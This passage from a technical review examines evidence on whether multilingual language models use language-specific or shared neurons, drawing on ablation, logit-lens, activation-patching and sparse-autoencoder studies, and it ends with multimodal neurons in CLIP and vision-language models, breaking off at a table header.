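They repeated the procedure with four groups of academic subjects in place of languages: quantitative subjects, biomedicine, the humanities and social sciences, and elementary science. A simple classifier trained on the models' activations could identify the subject of a question with over 85% accuracy, but no neuron had a share above 0.60 for any subject, compared with about 1% of neurons in the language experiment. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that networks form separate sets of neurons only where the training data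 is separate at the level of tokens. Chinese and English text have few tokens in common, while questions about biology and physics use much of the same vocabulary.

The damage to the languages is too large to dismiss, but several of the supporting claims are weaker than they look.

The language sets barely overlap, with a maximum intersection over union of 0.0029 between any two, and Armstrong and colleagues cite this as evidence of separation. But their selection method, like that of Kojima and colleagues, excludes shared neurons by design, because a neuron's shares add up to 1 and a high share in Chinese leaves little for Spanish. Two random selections of 2% would score about 0.010, so the overlap is lower than chance. The subject sets also barely overlap, with a maximum of 0.0162, although Armstrong and colleagues argue that subjects have no separate neurons.

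The same applies in part to the small values off the diagonal. A neuron with a high Chinese share is by definition much less active on English text, so setting it to zero there changes little. In two of the three models their average is negative, so the chosen sets harmed the other domains less than random sets did. But the selection does not guarantee large damage on the diagonal, so that part of the result is informative.

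Armstrong and colleagues also report ratios of diagonal to off-diagonal damage as high as 595 to 1. For Mistral-7B, the denominator is 0.006 nats after rounding, so the ratio could be anywhere from 518 (if the unrounded value were 0.0065) to 613 (if it were 0.0055). Ratios this high mostly reflect a denominator close to zero.

The contrast between languages and academic subjects is less stark than the researchers suggest. Removing a subject's neurons lowered accuracy by 12 to 18 percentage points on that subject and by 3 to 8 points on the others, which shows some separation between subjects. The researchers state that the ratio of the first drop to the second never exceeds 2.4, but their reported ranges imply a ratio of at least 3.9 for one of the models. The two experiments also used different measures. The subject tests measured accuracy on multiple-choice questions, while the language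 tests measured the likelihood of text.

Finally, they argue that larger models depend more heavily on such neurons, because the average damage rises from 1.82 to 3.37 nats. The comparison covers three models, each from a different family. Chinese accounts for almost two-thirds of the total damage in Mistral-7B, and the model's other three domains average only 1.63 nats.

Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, test the effect of size better, since they removed English and Chinese neurons from 17 models of 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. Model family seems to matter more than size. In the Qwen3 family, removing the Chinese neurons harmed Chinese 3.3 nats more than English at 0.6 billion parameters and 2.8 nats more at 32 billion, with no higher value in between. In the Llama 3 models, the difference grew from 6.0 nats at 1 billion parameters to 9.8 at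 8 billion, then fell to 8.8 at 70 billion.

### Code neurons and arithmetic

Armstrong and colleagues also tested the damaged models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems written in English. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Neurons removed | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 | 37.3 | 40.7 |
| Random | 36.0 | 29.3 | 34.0 |
| English | 37.3 | 16.0 | 32.0 |
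| Code | 18.7 | 5.3 | 18.0 |
| Spanish | 32.0 | 29.3 | 30.7 |
| Chinese | 34.7 | 19.3 | 34.7 |

Removing the code neurons left scores 17.3, 24.0 and 16.0 points lower than removing a random set did. These figures are imprecise because Armstrong and colleagues used 150 problems and one random set per model, and a score near 35% on 150 problems has a standard error of about 4 points. Removing random neurons raised Qwen's score by 5.3 points and lowered Llama's by 8.0. Compared with the unmodified models, removing the code neurons lowered scores by 12, 32 and 23 points. Removing them does the most harm in every model by either comparison, so the direction of the effect is fairly secure, though its size is uncertain.

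Armstrong and colleagues infer that mathematical reasoning depends on the neurons for code and not on those for English, but some of the "code" neurons may simply process digits, operators and equals signs, which are common in both Python programs and worked arithmetic. The results for Llama also don't fit a simple division, since removing its English neurons lowered its score by 13.3 points more than removing random ones, and removing its Chinese neurons lowered it by 10.0 points more. Armstrong and colleagues attribute the Chinese effect to Chinese mathematics in Llama's training data, but they assume the composition of that data without measuring it.

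### Why the results differ

Le and Li found that removing neurons for one language usually damages the others, while Armstrong and colleagues found almost no such damage. The two studies differed in their models, their measures, how many neurons they removed and how they chose them.

The gap is partly due to the measure used. Likelihood depends on every token of a text, including spelling, word endings and punctuation. A multiple-choice test only requires the model to prefer one answer to three others, and it may still do so after its command of the language has become much worse. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* applied both measures to the same sets of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. Removing a set lowered the log-likelihood of its own language by an average of 1.2 nats per token, which cuts the typical probability of the correct token to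 about 30% of its original value, but the same removal eliminated only 22% of the model's margin above guessing on Belebele. Removing LAPE's neurons, which had almost no effect in Le and Li's experiment, lowered the score by 2.75 points here.

The measure can't explain why CRANE's sets harm other languages, however, since the sets in Llama-3.1-8B spared them on both measures.

The number of neurons removed may contribute. For each language, Armstrong and colleagues removed about ten times as many neurons from Mistral-7B as there were in the largest single-language set in the Llama-3.1-8B experiment. Damage rose steeply as they removed up to 2% of neurons and levelled off by 5%. Le and Li don't report how many neurons they removed, so we can't tell where their experiment falls on this curve.

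The difference most likely comes from the selection rule. Ranking by share favours neurons that are nearly inactive in the other domains, so removing them does little damage there. CRANE requires low kurtosis in the other languages, but a neuron that contributes steadily to all texts in those languages can also have low kurtosis. CRANE may therefore select some general-purpose neurons, which would explain why removing its English set harms Chinese and Vietnamese so much.

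Wu and colleagues show how much this choice matters when the measure stays the same. They ranked neurons by activation multiplied by gradient, which estimates how much the loss would change if the neuron were removed, and then set the top fraction to zero. Removing Chinese neurons harmed Chinese more than English in all 17 models. Removing English neurons harmed English significantly more than Chinese in only five, so just those five showed a double dissociation. In nine of the models, they instead ranked neurons by the difference in activation between the two languages. With this ranking, the English effect was significant in seven models, and the Chinese effect appeared in seven rather than all nine.

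All 17 models passed a weaker test, which adds the extra harm to Chinese from removing the Chinese set to the extra harm to English from removing the English set. A model passes if the sum is positive. In Llama-3.1-70B, the two values were +8.8 and −4.2 nats, so it passed even though removing the "English" neurons harmed Chinese more than English. A positive sum shows that the two sets affect the languages differently, which is less than a double dissociation requires.

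### Writing a language and reasoning in it

If language-specific neurons help a model process a language, adjusting them might improve its performance in that language. Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, using Llama 3.1 8B and the 12-billion-parameter Mistral Nemo. They trained the models on a task in English, then tested them in languages such as Vietnamese, Hindi and Urdu while fixing the neurons for the test language at typical, high, low or zero values.

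On XNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, no adjustment raised accuracy by as much as one percentage point. Fixing LAPE's Urdu neurons at their mean raised Llama's accuracy from 70.0% to 70.4%, and many other adjustments lowered it. Results varied widely on XQuAD, where the model must answer a question by extracting words from a passage. The best adjustment raised the share of exactly correct Chinese answers from 56% to 61%, while others reduced it to almost zero.

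Training the language-specific neurons didn't help either, and training random neurons gave similar results. That comparison has little power because Mondal and colleagues also trained the attention layers in every case, and that alone may have been enough to learn the task.

Mondal and colleagues conclude that setting the neurons to zero does little harm to task performance, even though it raises perplexity. For LAPE's neurons, this is true of XNLI but not of XQuAD. Across the two models and three languages, zeroing them lowered scores by an average of 0.9 points on XNLI and 20 points on XQuAD. XNLI only requires the model to choose one of three labels, whereas XQuAD requires it to write an answer in the language whose neurons have been zeroed.

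This difference suggests that the neurons matter more for producing a language than for reasoning in it. Some of the XQuAD errors fit this interpretation closely. When Mondal and colleagues fixed Llama's Chinese neurons at their mean, the share of exactly correct answers fell from 56% to 10%, but the F1 score, which gives partial credit for the right words, only fell from 77.5 to 62.8. The model apparently still found much of the right answer but often failed to write it exactly. XQuAD may also be the more sensitive test because a model can be quite damaged and still choose correctly among three labels.

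*The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (Tezuka and Inoue, 2025) offers independent support. It selects neurons in LLaMA3-8B by the direction in which each one moves the residual stream. Some neurons in layers 1 to 20 move it towards a region that the languages share, and some in layers 21 to 32 move it towards a region particular to one language. The activity of the later group was more closely tied to the language of the text. Most of the earlier group had little connection to any one language, but the model needed them to answer factual questions, especially in Italian and Dutch. On questions the model had originally answered well, zeroing 1,000 of them lowered the F1 score by 0.49 in Italian, 0.41 in Dutch, 0.15 in Japanese and 0.06 in Korean, compared with at most 0.04 for random neurons from the same layers.

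Le and Li's tests of free writing, in which GPT-4o rated the damaged models' answers from 1 to 10, had mixed results. In the chat version of LLaMA2-7B, removing CRANE's Vietnamese set lowered the rating for Vietnamese from 7.0 to 4.9 and barely changed English, from 8.0 to 7.9, a far more selective effect than the same set had on multiple-choice questions in the base model. But removing the English set lowered Vietnamese by 3.8 and English by only 2.0. Le and Li didn't test random sets in the chat model, so the general effect of removing that many neurons is unknown.

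Single-language neurons can't serve only to produce text either, because removing them from Llama-3.1-8B also lowered accuracy in their own language on Belebele, which requires no writing. The same removal lowered accuracy on MGSM, a multilingual version of GSM8K, by 9.4 points in the neurons' own language and 0.2 points in the others. The MGSM result is harder to interpret, because a model that writes out its working in French can go wrong through bad French as well as bad arithmetic. Varying the languages of the question and answer separately would help distinguish the two. If French neurons mainly produce French, removing them should do little harm when the model answers French questions in English, and much more when it answers English questions in French.

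## How a sentence passes through a multilingual model

If language-specific neurons mostly help a model read and write a language, other parts must handle the steps between reading and writing. On a widely held account, when a model is given the French prompt "Le contraire de 'petit' est" ("The opposite of 'small' is"), its first layers process the prompt in a way that depends on French, its middle layers get from smallness to largeness much as they would for an English or Chinese prompt, and its last layers turn the result into "grand". Routing in some mixture-of-experts models follows a matching pattern. The evidence for a shared middle stage is fairly strong, but most of it concerns whole vectors and directions instead of single neurons. It also leaves open whether this stage is neutral between languages or closer to English.

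### Reading intermediate layers as words

The account grew out of a technique called the logit lens. At the end of a transformer, the model compares the residual-stream vector with an output vector for every token in its vocabulary, and turns the dot products into probabilities for the next token. The logit lens applies this last step early, to the vector x_j from layer j:

p = softmax(W · norm(x_j))

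W holds the output vectors, norm rescales x_j as the model does after its last layer, and softmax turns the dot products into positive numbers that add up to 1. The result is what the model would predict if every layer after j did nothing.

Wendler and colleagues applied the logit lens to Llama 2 models in 2024. In one example, the model had to translate the French word "fleur" into Chinese. In the first half of the layers, the lens gives no sensible word. Most of the probability then moves abruptly to the English "flower", although the task involves only French and Chinese. It moves to the Chinese word only near the end.

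Later that year, Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues proposed the semantic hub hypothesis, named after a theory in neuroscience. Under this hypothesis, inputs with similar meanings get nearby vectors in the middle layers, whatever their language or modality. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) summarise both studies as finding that intermediate layers decode mainly to English for every kind of input.

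In *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B and described it as a workflow. The early layers convert the question into English, the middle layers solve it in English, and the last layers write the answer in the original language. In the middle layers, the attention blocks do the reasoning and the feed-forward blocks supply knowledge learned in several languages.

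They tested this by removing neurons one stage at a time. A "neuron" here is a single row or column of any weight matrix, including those in the attention blocks. A neuron counts as French if setting it to zero changes its layer's output by more than a threshold on every French text in the sample. The table shows how removing such neurons changed Mistral-7B's scores, in points.

| Neurons removed | Test | English | Other languages |
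|---|---|---|---|
| Early layers | XQuAD (reading) | −0.9 | −7.4 |
| Middle layers, all | MGSM (mathematics) | −7.8 | −7.9 |
| Middle layers, attention | X-CSQA (common sense) | −10.1 | −8.6 |
| Middle layers, feed-forward | X-CSQA (common sense) | −0.1 | −2.4 |
| Last layers | XLSum (summarising) | +0.3 | −1.5 |

The first row fits an early stage that matters little for processing English, but the test isn't fully independent because Zhao and colleagues used the Chinese part of XQuAD to decide where each stage begins and ends. In the second and third rows, performance drops about as much in English as in the other languages, as we would expect if the languages share the middle of the model.

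Zhao and colleagues interpret those two rows as evidence that the model reasons in English, but the table can't establish this. If French and English need the same neurons, the result doesn't identify which language those neurons belong to. Removing random neurons from the middle layers also lowered the English score on MGSM by 6.8 points, almost as much as the 7.8-point drop in the table.

Their definition can also include neurons that every language needs, because it doesn't require a French neuron to be unimportant for other languages. Removing all the neurons identified for a language, about 0.13% of the model, cut Mistral's average summarising score from 25.8 to 0.2. When they spared the neurons associated with English and removed only those in the last layers, the score fell by 1.5 points. Part of the larger drop may therefore come from removing neurons that English also uses. Their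 training experiment also suggests that some of the neurons are shared with English. Training only the neurons for Vietnamese, Thai, Arabic or Swahili, on 400 documents in that language, raised scores in those languages by 1.7 to 2.9 points. It also raised English scores by 3.5 points, without any English training text.

### Moving a concept from one prompt to another

The logit lens is only a way to observe a model, but Dumas and colleagues intervened with activation patching, which means copying a vector from one run of a model into another to see how the output changes. They started with Llama 2 7B and two translation prompts, each with five worked examples. In the source prompt, the task is to translate the word for "book" from German to Italian. In the target prompt, it is to translate the word for "lemon" from French to Chinese. They took the residual-stream vector at the last token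 of the source prompt, after a given layer, and inserted it at the last token of the target prompt, after the same layer.

The output depended on the layer:

- Up to layer 11, the model still answered "lemon" in Chinese.
- From layers 12 to 16, it answered "lemon" in Italian.
- From about layer 17 onwards, it answered "book" in Italian.

At the last token, the model settles the output language before the word's meaning arrives. Between these two points, the patch can replace the language without changing the meaning. But Dumas and colleagues note that Fierro and colleagues found the opposite order when models recalled facts.

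To get the missing combination, "book" in Chinese, Dumas and colleagues patched the position of the word itself instead of the last token, replacing its vectors from a chosen layer through the final layer. The model answered "book" in Chinese as long as the patch began at layer 15 or earlier. Patches that began later had no effect because the attention blocks had already copied the word's meaning to the last token.

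Two explanations remained. The model might represent the concept in a language-independent form and then write it in Chinese, or it might hold a German version of "book" and convert it to Chinese. The second design needs a separate conversion from each language to every other, which makes 90 conversions for ten languages. A common form needs only ten ways of writing it out.

Dumas and colleagues separated the two by averaging. Suppose the vector for a word is the sum of a concept part c and a language part l. Averaging the vectors for "book" over k languages gives

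mean = c + (l_1 + l_2 + … + l_k) / k

One experiment averaged a model's activations for the same concept across German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian source words, then patched the result into a French-to-Chinese translation prompt. The probability of the correct Chinese word rose, because averaging preserves the concept while blurring the languages together. If concept and language were inseparable, the average would be too muddled to translate into Chinese. Averaging over different prompts in the same pair of languages brought no such gain, so the benefit came from mixing languages and not just from smoothing out noise.

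When Dumas and colleagues patched the averaged vectors into a prompt asking for a definition instead of a translation, the model wrote definitions about as good as those it wrote when the prompt contained the word itself. The translation result held for models with different training data, including Qwen 1.5 7B, the deliberately multilingual Aya 23 8B and the much larger Llama 2 70B.

This is the most direct evidence that later layers can use a concept from one language as readily as from another, but it has limits. The words were simple ones with close equivalents in each language. Dumas and colleagues acknowledge that averaging would also succeed if the vectors for different languages were merely similar and still depended partly on language. A patch also replaces the whole vector at a position, so the experiment cannot identify the neurons that produced it, which could be quite different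 for the German and Russian words for "book".

### Shared grammar and a shared circuit

Concrete nouns may be an easy case. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) studied grammar, where languages differ more, in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*. They trained sparse autoencoders on layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, whose training text they say is over 90% English, and of Aya-23-8B, whose developers balanced 23 languages.

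For each language and each grammatical concept, such as number, gender or tense, they trained a simple classifier to detect the concept from the model's activations. They then estimated each autoencoder feature's influence on the classifier's output by multiplying the gradient by the change in the feature, and kept the 32 most influential features. For the same concept, the sets from two languages shared up to about 21 of their 32 features (an intersection over union of 0.5). One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark gender.

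Two random sets of 32 features would score below 0.001, since the dictionary has more than 20,000. Different concepts, a more demanding comparison, shared 13.9% of their multilingual features on average. Masculine and singular, which many languages express with a single ending, shared 40.6%.

Brinkmann and colleagues then removed features and retested the classifiers. Removing every feature that mattered in at least two languages lowered average performance in Llama 3 to 61%, close to guessing. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features lowered it to 64%, so a small number of features accounts for most of the drop. But the drop is in the performance of the classifiers, which aren't part of the model. The researchers also chose the features for their influence on the classifiers, so removing them was certain to lower performance somewhat. The experiment does show that the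 influential features were mostly shared across languages.

To test the effect on the model's own output, they fixed a single feature at an unusually high or low value while Llama 3 translated sentences between English, French, German and Turkish. This was often enough to change the tense, number or gender of the translation, usually without changing the other two. For some concepts one feature wasn't enough, and the value needed depended on the language. Some features that strongly influenced a classifier had little effect on what the model wrote.

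Sharing was about equally common in Llama 3 and Aya, so it doesn't seem to require balanced training data. However, the autoencoders for both models were trained mostly on English text, which leaves less room in the dictionary for features specific to Turkish or Hebrew. The overlap may therefore look larger than it is, even though Brinkmann and colleagues checked that the autoencoders could reconstruct other languages.

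In March 2025 Anthropic traced the whole computation Claude 3.5 Haiku performs when prompted for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Anthropic approximated the model's feed-forward blocks with a second network that uses sparse features, then drew a graph of which features influence which. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Willison (2025) reports that the model uses similar circuits for the same prompt in all three languages.

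In all three versions, features for smallness and for the relation "opposite" lead to features for largeness. Separate features track the language of the prompt, and in the later layers they combine with largeness to produce "large", "grand" or the Chinese equivalent. Anthropic then swapped each set of features in turn. Replacing "opposite" with "synonym" changed the operation in every language, replacing "small" with "hot" changed the starting concept, and replacing the language features changed the language of the answer. The operation, starting concept and language can vary independently, much like concept and language in the patching experiments.

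Anthropic also compared paragraphs with their translations and measured how many active features they shared. The overlap was low in the first and last layers and highest in the middle. The proportion of shared features was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model, and the increase was largest for language pairs with different scripts, such as English and Chinese. This suggests that sharing grows with scale but can't establish it, because the comparison covers only two models, both from one company and of undisclosed size.

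A shared circuit need not involve shared neurons. Zhang, Yu and colleagues compared English and Chinese in multilingual and single-language models, and found evidence that the same circuit handles grammatical processes shared by both languages. Separately trained models share no weights, so "the same circuit" in two such models can only mean the same design. The swapping experiments within one multilingual model are stronger evidence of sharing, because the same features, not just similar ones, drive the answer in each language.

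### Neurons that carry a sentence in and out

If languages share a common region in the middle of the model, the model must move French input into that region and then turn the result back into French. Tezuka and Inoue attribute this to two groups of neurons they found in LLaMA3-8B, which they call transfer neurons. Type-1 neurons, in the earlier layers, move representations into the shared region, and type-2 neurons, in the later layers, move them out.

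They find these neurons by measuring how far each one moves a vector. Let x be the vector just before a feed-forward block, a × w_out what a neuron adds to it, and c the centre of the region in question. The neuron's score is the average over many sentences of

cos(x + a × w_out, c) − cos(x, c)

A positive score means the neuron turns the vector towards c. For type-2 neurons, c is the average vector of sentences in the language. For type-1 neurons, c is the average over sentences in that language and their English translations. The common region therefore includes English by definition, so the method can't test whether that region is neutral.

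In LLaMA3-8B, sentences and their translations have more similar vectors in the middle layers than unrelated sentences do. Zeroing the top 1,000 type-1 neurons, 0.2% of the total, removed most of that difference, while zeroing 1,000 random neurons from the same layers barely changed it. The vectors ended up in the wrong region and also largely stopped reflecting which sentences had the same meaning. Zeroing the top 1,000 type-2 neurons delayed the movement back towards each language in the final layers, far more than zeroing random neurons did. Some of this follows from how the neurons were selected, since removing neurons that push vectors towards a point will leave the vectors further from it, but the lost distinction between translations and unrelated sentences is less predictable.

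The same intervention on type-1 neurons also reduced the model's factual accuracy, but the differences between languages don't follow the pattern the hypothesis suggests. Similarity between translations was best preserved in Dutch and Italian, which Tezuka and Inoue attribute to these languages starting out close to English. Yet the model lost far more of its correct answers in Dutch and Italian than in Japanese and Korean. If answers depended on reaching the common region, the languages that failed to reach it should have lost the most. Perhaps the Dutch and Italian sets contain more general-purpose neurons, or perhaps the model can answer some Japanese and Korean questions without passing through the common region. Even without the intervention, Japanese and Korean never fully merged with English.

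Type-2 neurons look more language-specific than type-1 neurons. Tezuka and Inoue measured how much of the variation in a neuron's activation depends on whether the text is in the target language. For the ten strongest type-2 neurons, this was 76% in Korean, 54% in Japanese, and about 30% in Dutch and Italian. For type-1 neurons, it was around 5% or less, except in Japanese. The type-1 sets for different languages also overlap more. Dutch and Italian have an intersection over union of 0.75 for type-1 neurons and 0.51 for type-2, while Japanese and Dutch have 0.39 and 0.23. This would make sense if type-1 neurons move many languages toward a shared representation and type-2 neurons then move them toward separate representations for each output language.

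A neuron that responds only to Korean may therefore convert text rather than store knowledge. Removing it could ruin the model's Korean without affecting what the model knows about Korea. That would explain why removing language-specific neurons did much more harm when a model had to write an answer than when it had to choose a label. If the conversion of the input is faulty, the model could also fail to reach knowledge it has, and the knowledge would seem to be missing. *Bridging the Language Gap*, by Sun, Huang and colleagues, describes models that can answer a multi-step question in English but fail the same question in another language, and faulty conversion is one possible reason.

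The layers don't divide cleanly by function, however. In *Linguistic Neuron Overlap Patterns to Facilitate Cross-lingual Transfer on Low-resource Languages*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025) selected the neurons that are active most often in each language, whether or not they are also active in others. In LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B, the neurons that pairs of languages shared were concentrated in the middle and final layers, so some of the neurons involved in producing text evidently serve several languages. Arabic shared more neurons with Hebrew, a related language, than with Swahili. Wang and colleagues didn't reliably find greater overlap between related languages in BLOOMZ.

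### Has sharing increased?

Most of these experiments used models from 2023 and 2024. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, looked for a trend across 20 open models of 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, from the first LLaMA to Gemma 3. They used English, Chinese, French, German, Thai and Swahili.

A neuron counts for a language if removing it noticeably changes the model's output on the texts tested in that language. A neuron is shared if it counts for all six languages. Each language's remaining neurons are called "exclusive", which is misleading because a neuron that counts for five of the six languages is labeled exclusive in each of those five. Each group makes up around 0.3% of all neurons. The main measure is the number of shared neurons divided by the average number of exclusive ones.

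Within a model series, this ratio rose with each generation, for example from Qwen1.5-7B to Qwen2-7B to Qwen2.5-7B. It also rose with scores on multilingual tests. The correlation averaged 0.92 within groups of similar models, but a high correlation is easy to get in groups this small. A looser threshold also raises the ratio by counting more neurons in every language, so the trend is reliable only if the thresholds are equivalent across models.

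The second measure compares the importance of shared and exclusive neurons. For each language, Chen and colleagues remove each group separately, divide the resulting rise in perplexity by the number of neurons removed, and take the ratio of the two results. In LLaMA-1 and the Qwen1.5 models, the two groups were about equally important. In the Qwen2.5 models, removing the shared neurons often raised perplexity by several orders of magnitude more than removing the exclusive ones.

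Perplexity exaggerates this contrast. Suppose a model has a perplexity of 10, and removing one group adds 2 nats to its average negative log-likelihood while removing the other adds 9. The second increase is 4.5 times the first. But perplexity rises by about 64 in the first case and 81,000 in the second, which is more than 1,200 times as much. Under a different measure, the trend would have the same direction, but the difference might no longer be "several orders of magnitude".

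In Chen and colleagues' experiment, newer models depended more on a small set of neurons in every language. Chen and colleagues conclude that these shared neurons have come to support abstract thought, which is a broader claim than the experiment supports. The neurons could carry meaning, or they could do something any text requires, such as keeping activations in a workable range. The latter may also be true of the all-shared neurons that Wang and colleagues removed from BLOOMZ.

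Chen and colleagues found some support for this idea by training either the shared or the exclusive neurons on ordinary text and testing the models on MGSM. In Llama-3.2-3B, training the shared neurons helped more (5.7 points against 3.6). In Llama-3.1-8B, where the shared neurons already mattered most, training the exclusive ones added 4.0 points. Chen and colleagues suggest that the shared neurons had little room left to improve. Training random neurons changed the average by a point or less. Mondal and colleagues, by contrast, failed to improve Llama 3.1 8B through its language-specific neurons, though the two groups selected neurons differently and trained them on different material.

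Chen and colleagues didn't test larger models, citing a lack of computing power. Dumas and colleagues included a model with 70 billion parameters, but it dates from 2023. It is still unclear whether the ratio keeps rising in much larger and newer models.

### Neutral or tilted towards English?

In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) argue that models make their key decisions in a space closest to English. They applied the logit lens to sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin. For words that carry much of the meaning, the models first produced vectors close to English and then the word in the target language.

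The lens is a poor measure of how English a vector is, because softmax magnifies small differences. Suppose a vector in the middle layers has a dot product of 22 with the output vector for "flower" and 20 with those for the French and Chinese equivalents. If no other token comes close, the lens assigns 79% to English and 11% to each of the others, so a dot product only 10% larger looks like a strong preference for English. The lens also expresses every vector as tokens, so even a vector for a language-neutral idea of a flower would come out as a word in some language. And because the lens only compares vectors with the output vocabulary, the early layers may contain information even when it finds no sensible word there. Wendler and colleagues concluded only that Llama 2's concepts lie closer to English than to other languages, not that it thinks in English words.

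Schut and colleagues also have evidence that doesn't depend on the lens. They steered models by adding a direction to their activations, and this worked better with directions computed from English text than with directions from the language the model was reading and writing. This is causal evidence of a bias toward English, but models usually handle English best, so an English direction may just be a cleaner estimate of the same concept. Anthropic found another kind of bias toward English in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its shared features connect more directly to English output words, while French and Chinese words depend more on the features that track the language, as though English were the default.

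If a model had to work in English, translating a question into English first should seldom hurt. *When Language Shapes Thought* (2025), however, found that GPT and Gemini answered better in the original language than in English translation for every language tested, and that Llama and Mistral mostly did too, with Arabic as an exception. It concludes that models are "locally monolingual", relying on the input language for internal processing as well as for writing. The scores don't establish this, because translation can lose a name or a nuance, and a question about Korea may draw on facts that the model learned mainly from Korean text. Either effect would favour the original language even if the middle layers were entirely shared across languages.

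Xu and colleagues also found evidence against the idea that the middle layers work purely in English. LLaMA 3 translated 47.0% of Arabic words correctly into Hebrew, and 64.5% when the prompt named English as a bridge. If the model already passed through the English word internally, the hint should have added little. The gain suggests that without the hint, the model took a different route, or at least a less reliable one.

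The best way to separate "common" from "English" is to change the training data. Zhao and colleagues found that Chinese Llama, which focuses on Chinese and English, uses mainly Chinese in its middle layers, whatever the language of the question. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) trained models with different proportions of English and traced them with a method like Anthropic's. It found that multilingual models use consistent internal circuits to process equivalent questions, and that the mix of training languages shapes their internal representations. In these models, too, a few features in the last layers control the output language, and changing those features switches the language.

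The representation that languages share in the middle layers therefore need not be centred on English. It probably leans towards English where English dominates the training text, as it leans towards Chinese in Chinese Llama. How much this matters depends on how much meaning is lost. Chinese and Japanese have different words for an older and a younger brother, while English normally uses "brother" for both. If the middle layers reduced meanings to English words, this distinction would disappear in translation from Chinese to Japanese. Patching the Chinese vector for "older brother" into a prompt that translates into Japanese would show whether the distinction survives. Dumas and colleagues left such cases for later work, giving as an example the German word "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods.

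## Neurons that respond to images, to text or to both

A neuron that responds to both a photograph and a word would be more surprising than one that responds to two languages. French and Chinese both reach a language model as text tokens, but a photograph has to be input differently. The idea that a single neuron can respond to both images and words comes from neuroscience.

### Concept cells and CLIP

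Surgeons sometimes implant electrodes in the brains of people with severe epilepsy, which lets researchers record single neurons while patients look at pictures. In 2005 Quian Quiroga and colleagues described a neuron that fired for seven different pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston but not for 80 pictures of other celebrities, animals and places. According to *Perceptual and contextual awareness*, a person's written name, or the name spoken by a synthetic voice, could also trigger such responses, so researchers called these neurons concept cells.

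Most cells that are selective for a picture don't respond to the written name of what it shows. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* reports 314 neurons that each responded to exactly one picture, of which 86 (27%) also responded to the written name. Concept cells aren't always specific to one person. *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* notes that the Aniston neuron also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*.

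A cell that responds to both a picture of something and its name may receive the two by different routes. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* describes concept cells as members of larger groups, in which the picture and the name first activate different cells and the activity then spreads to the rest.

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, 2021) reports units in CLIP's image encoder that resemble concept cells. One responds to photographs of Spider-Man, comic drawings of him and the written word "spider". The encoder can't take typed text, so the word has to be part of a picture. The nearest parallel is a concept cell that responds to a face and a written name, which are both seen, and CLIP has no equivalent of the spoken name.

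### Text neurons put to new use

Typed words and images pass through the same neurons in a language model with an image adapter. In *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) studied an extreme case, in which the language model had been trained only on text and the image encoder only on images. The language model was GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and stayed frozen. Its only link to the image encoder, BEIT, was a linear layer trained on captioned images. This layer turned each picture into 196 vectors, one per patch, which GPT-J processed like word embeddings to write a caption.

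The translation from image to text seems to happen inside GPT-J. To check whether the linear layer had already done it, by mapping a patch of horse to a vector close to the embedding of "horse", Schwettmann and colleagues looked up the five tokens nearest to each image vector and measured how well they described the picture, using a score based on CLIP. These tokens scored 19.17, about the same as tokens near random vectors (19.22) and well below nouns from human descriptions (27.89). The image vectors must contain information about the picture, since GPT-J has no other source for its caption, but the tokens nearest to them don't describe it.

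To find the neurons responsible, they gave each one a score for its effect on the first noun in the caption:

g = z × ∂y/∂z

Here z is the neuron's value before the activation function and y is the noun's logit, its score before softmax. If z is 2 and the logit for "horse" rises by 0.3 per unit of z, then g is 0.6. g is a rough estimate of how far the logit would fall without the neuron, and a single backward pass computes it for all 459,000 neurons.

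They then decoded the highest-scoring neurons by applying the logit lens to each one's output weight vector, which gives the words the neuron promotes. For neuron 2019 in layer 14, these include "horses", "racing", "ponies" and "ridden". Only about half of the 100 top neurons for each image produced lists made up mostly of English words. The best of these lists scored 23.43 on average against their own images and 21.74 against the wrong ones. GPT-J's full captions scored 23.62, but this compares a single caption with the best of many lists, so the comparison with the wrong images is more informative.

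Ablating the 6,400 highest-scoring neurons, or 1.4% of the total, cut the probability of the noun by 80% on average. Ablating the same number of random neurons from the same layers barely changed it. The researchers had chosen the neurons for their estimated effect on that noun, so some drop was certain. The size of the drop shows that the caption depends heavily on a small share of the network, though that share is still thousands of neurons rather than a single "horse neuron".

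Because GPT-J was frozen, these are all text neurons reused for images. A neuron that promotes "horses" in response to a picture would also promote that word if it were active while GPT-J read about a stable. It is less certain that the neuron would be active on such text, since the experiments measured these neurons on images.

### Sorting neurons by the tokens that activate them

Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, directly compared neurons' responses to image and text tokens. They gave the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA 1.5 model 23,000 images with detailed descriptions and kept the 50 examples that activated each neuron most. They then set negative activations to 0 and rescaled the rest so that each neuron's maximum was 10.

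An example counts as visual if the neuron's activation exceeds 2 on more than four image tokens, and as text if it exceeds 3 on more than two text tokens. An example that passes both tests is multimodal, and one that passes neither is unknown. A neuron with 45 visual examples out of 50 has a 90% probability of being visual. The table shows how many neurons in LLaVA and the 8-billion-parameter InternVL 2.5 had a probability above 80% for one type.

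| Type of neuron | LLaVA 1.5 | InternVL 2.5 |
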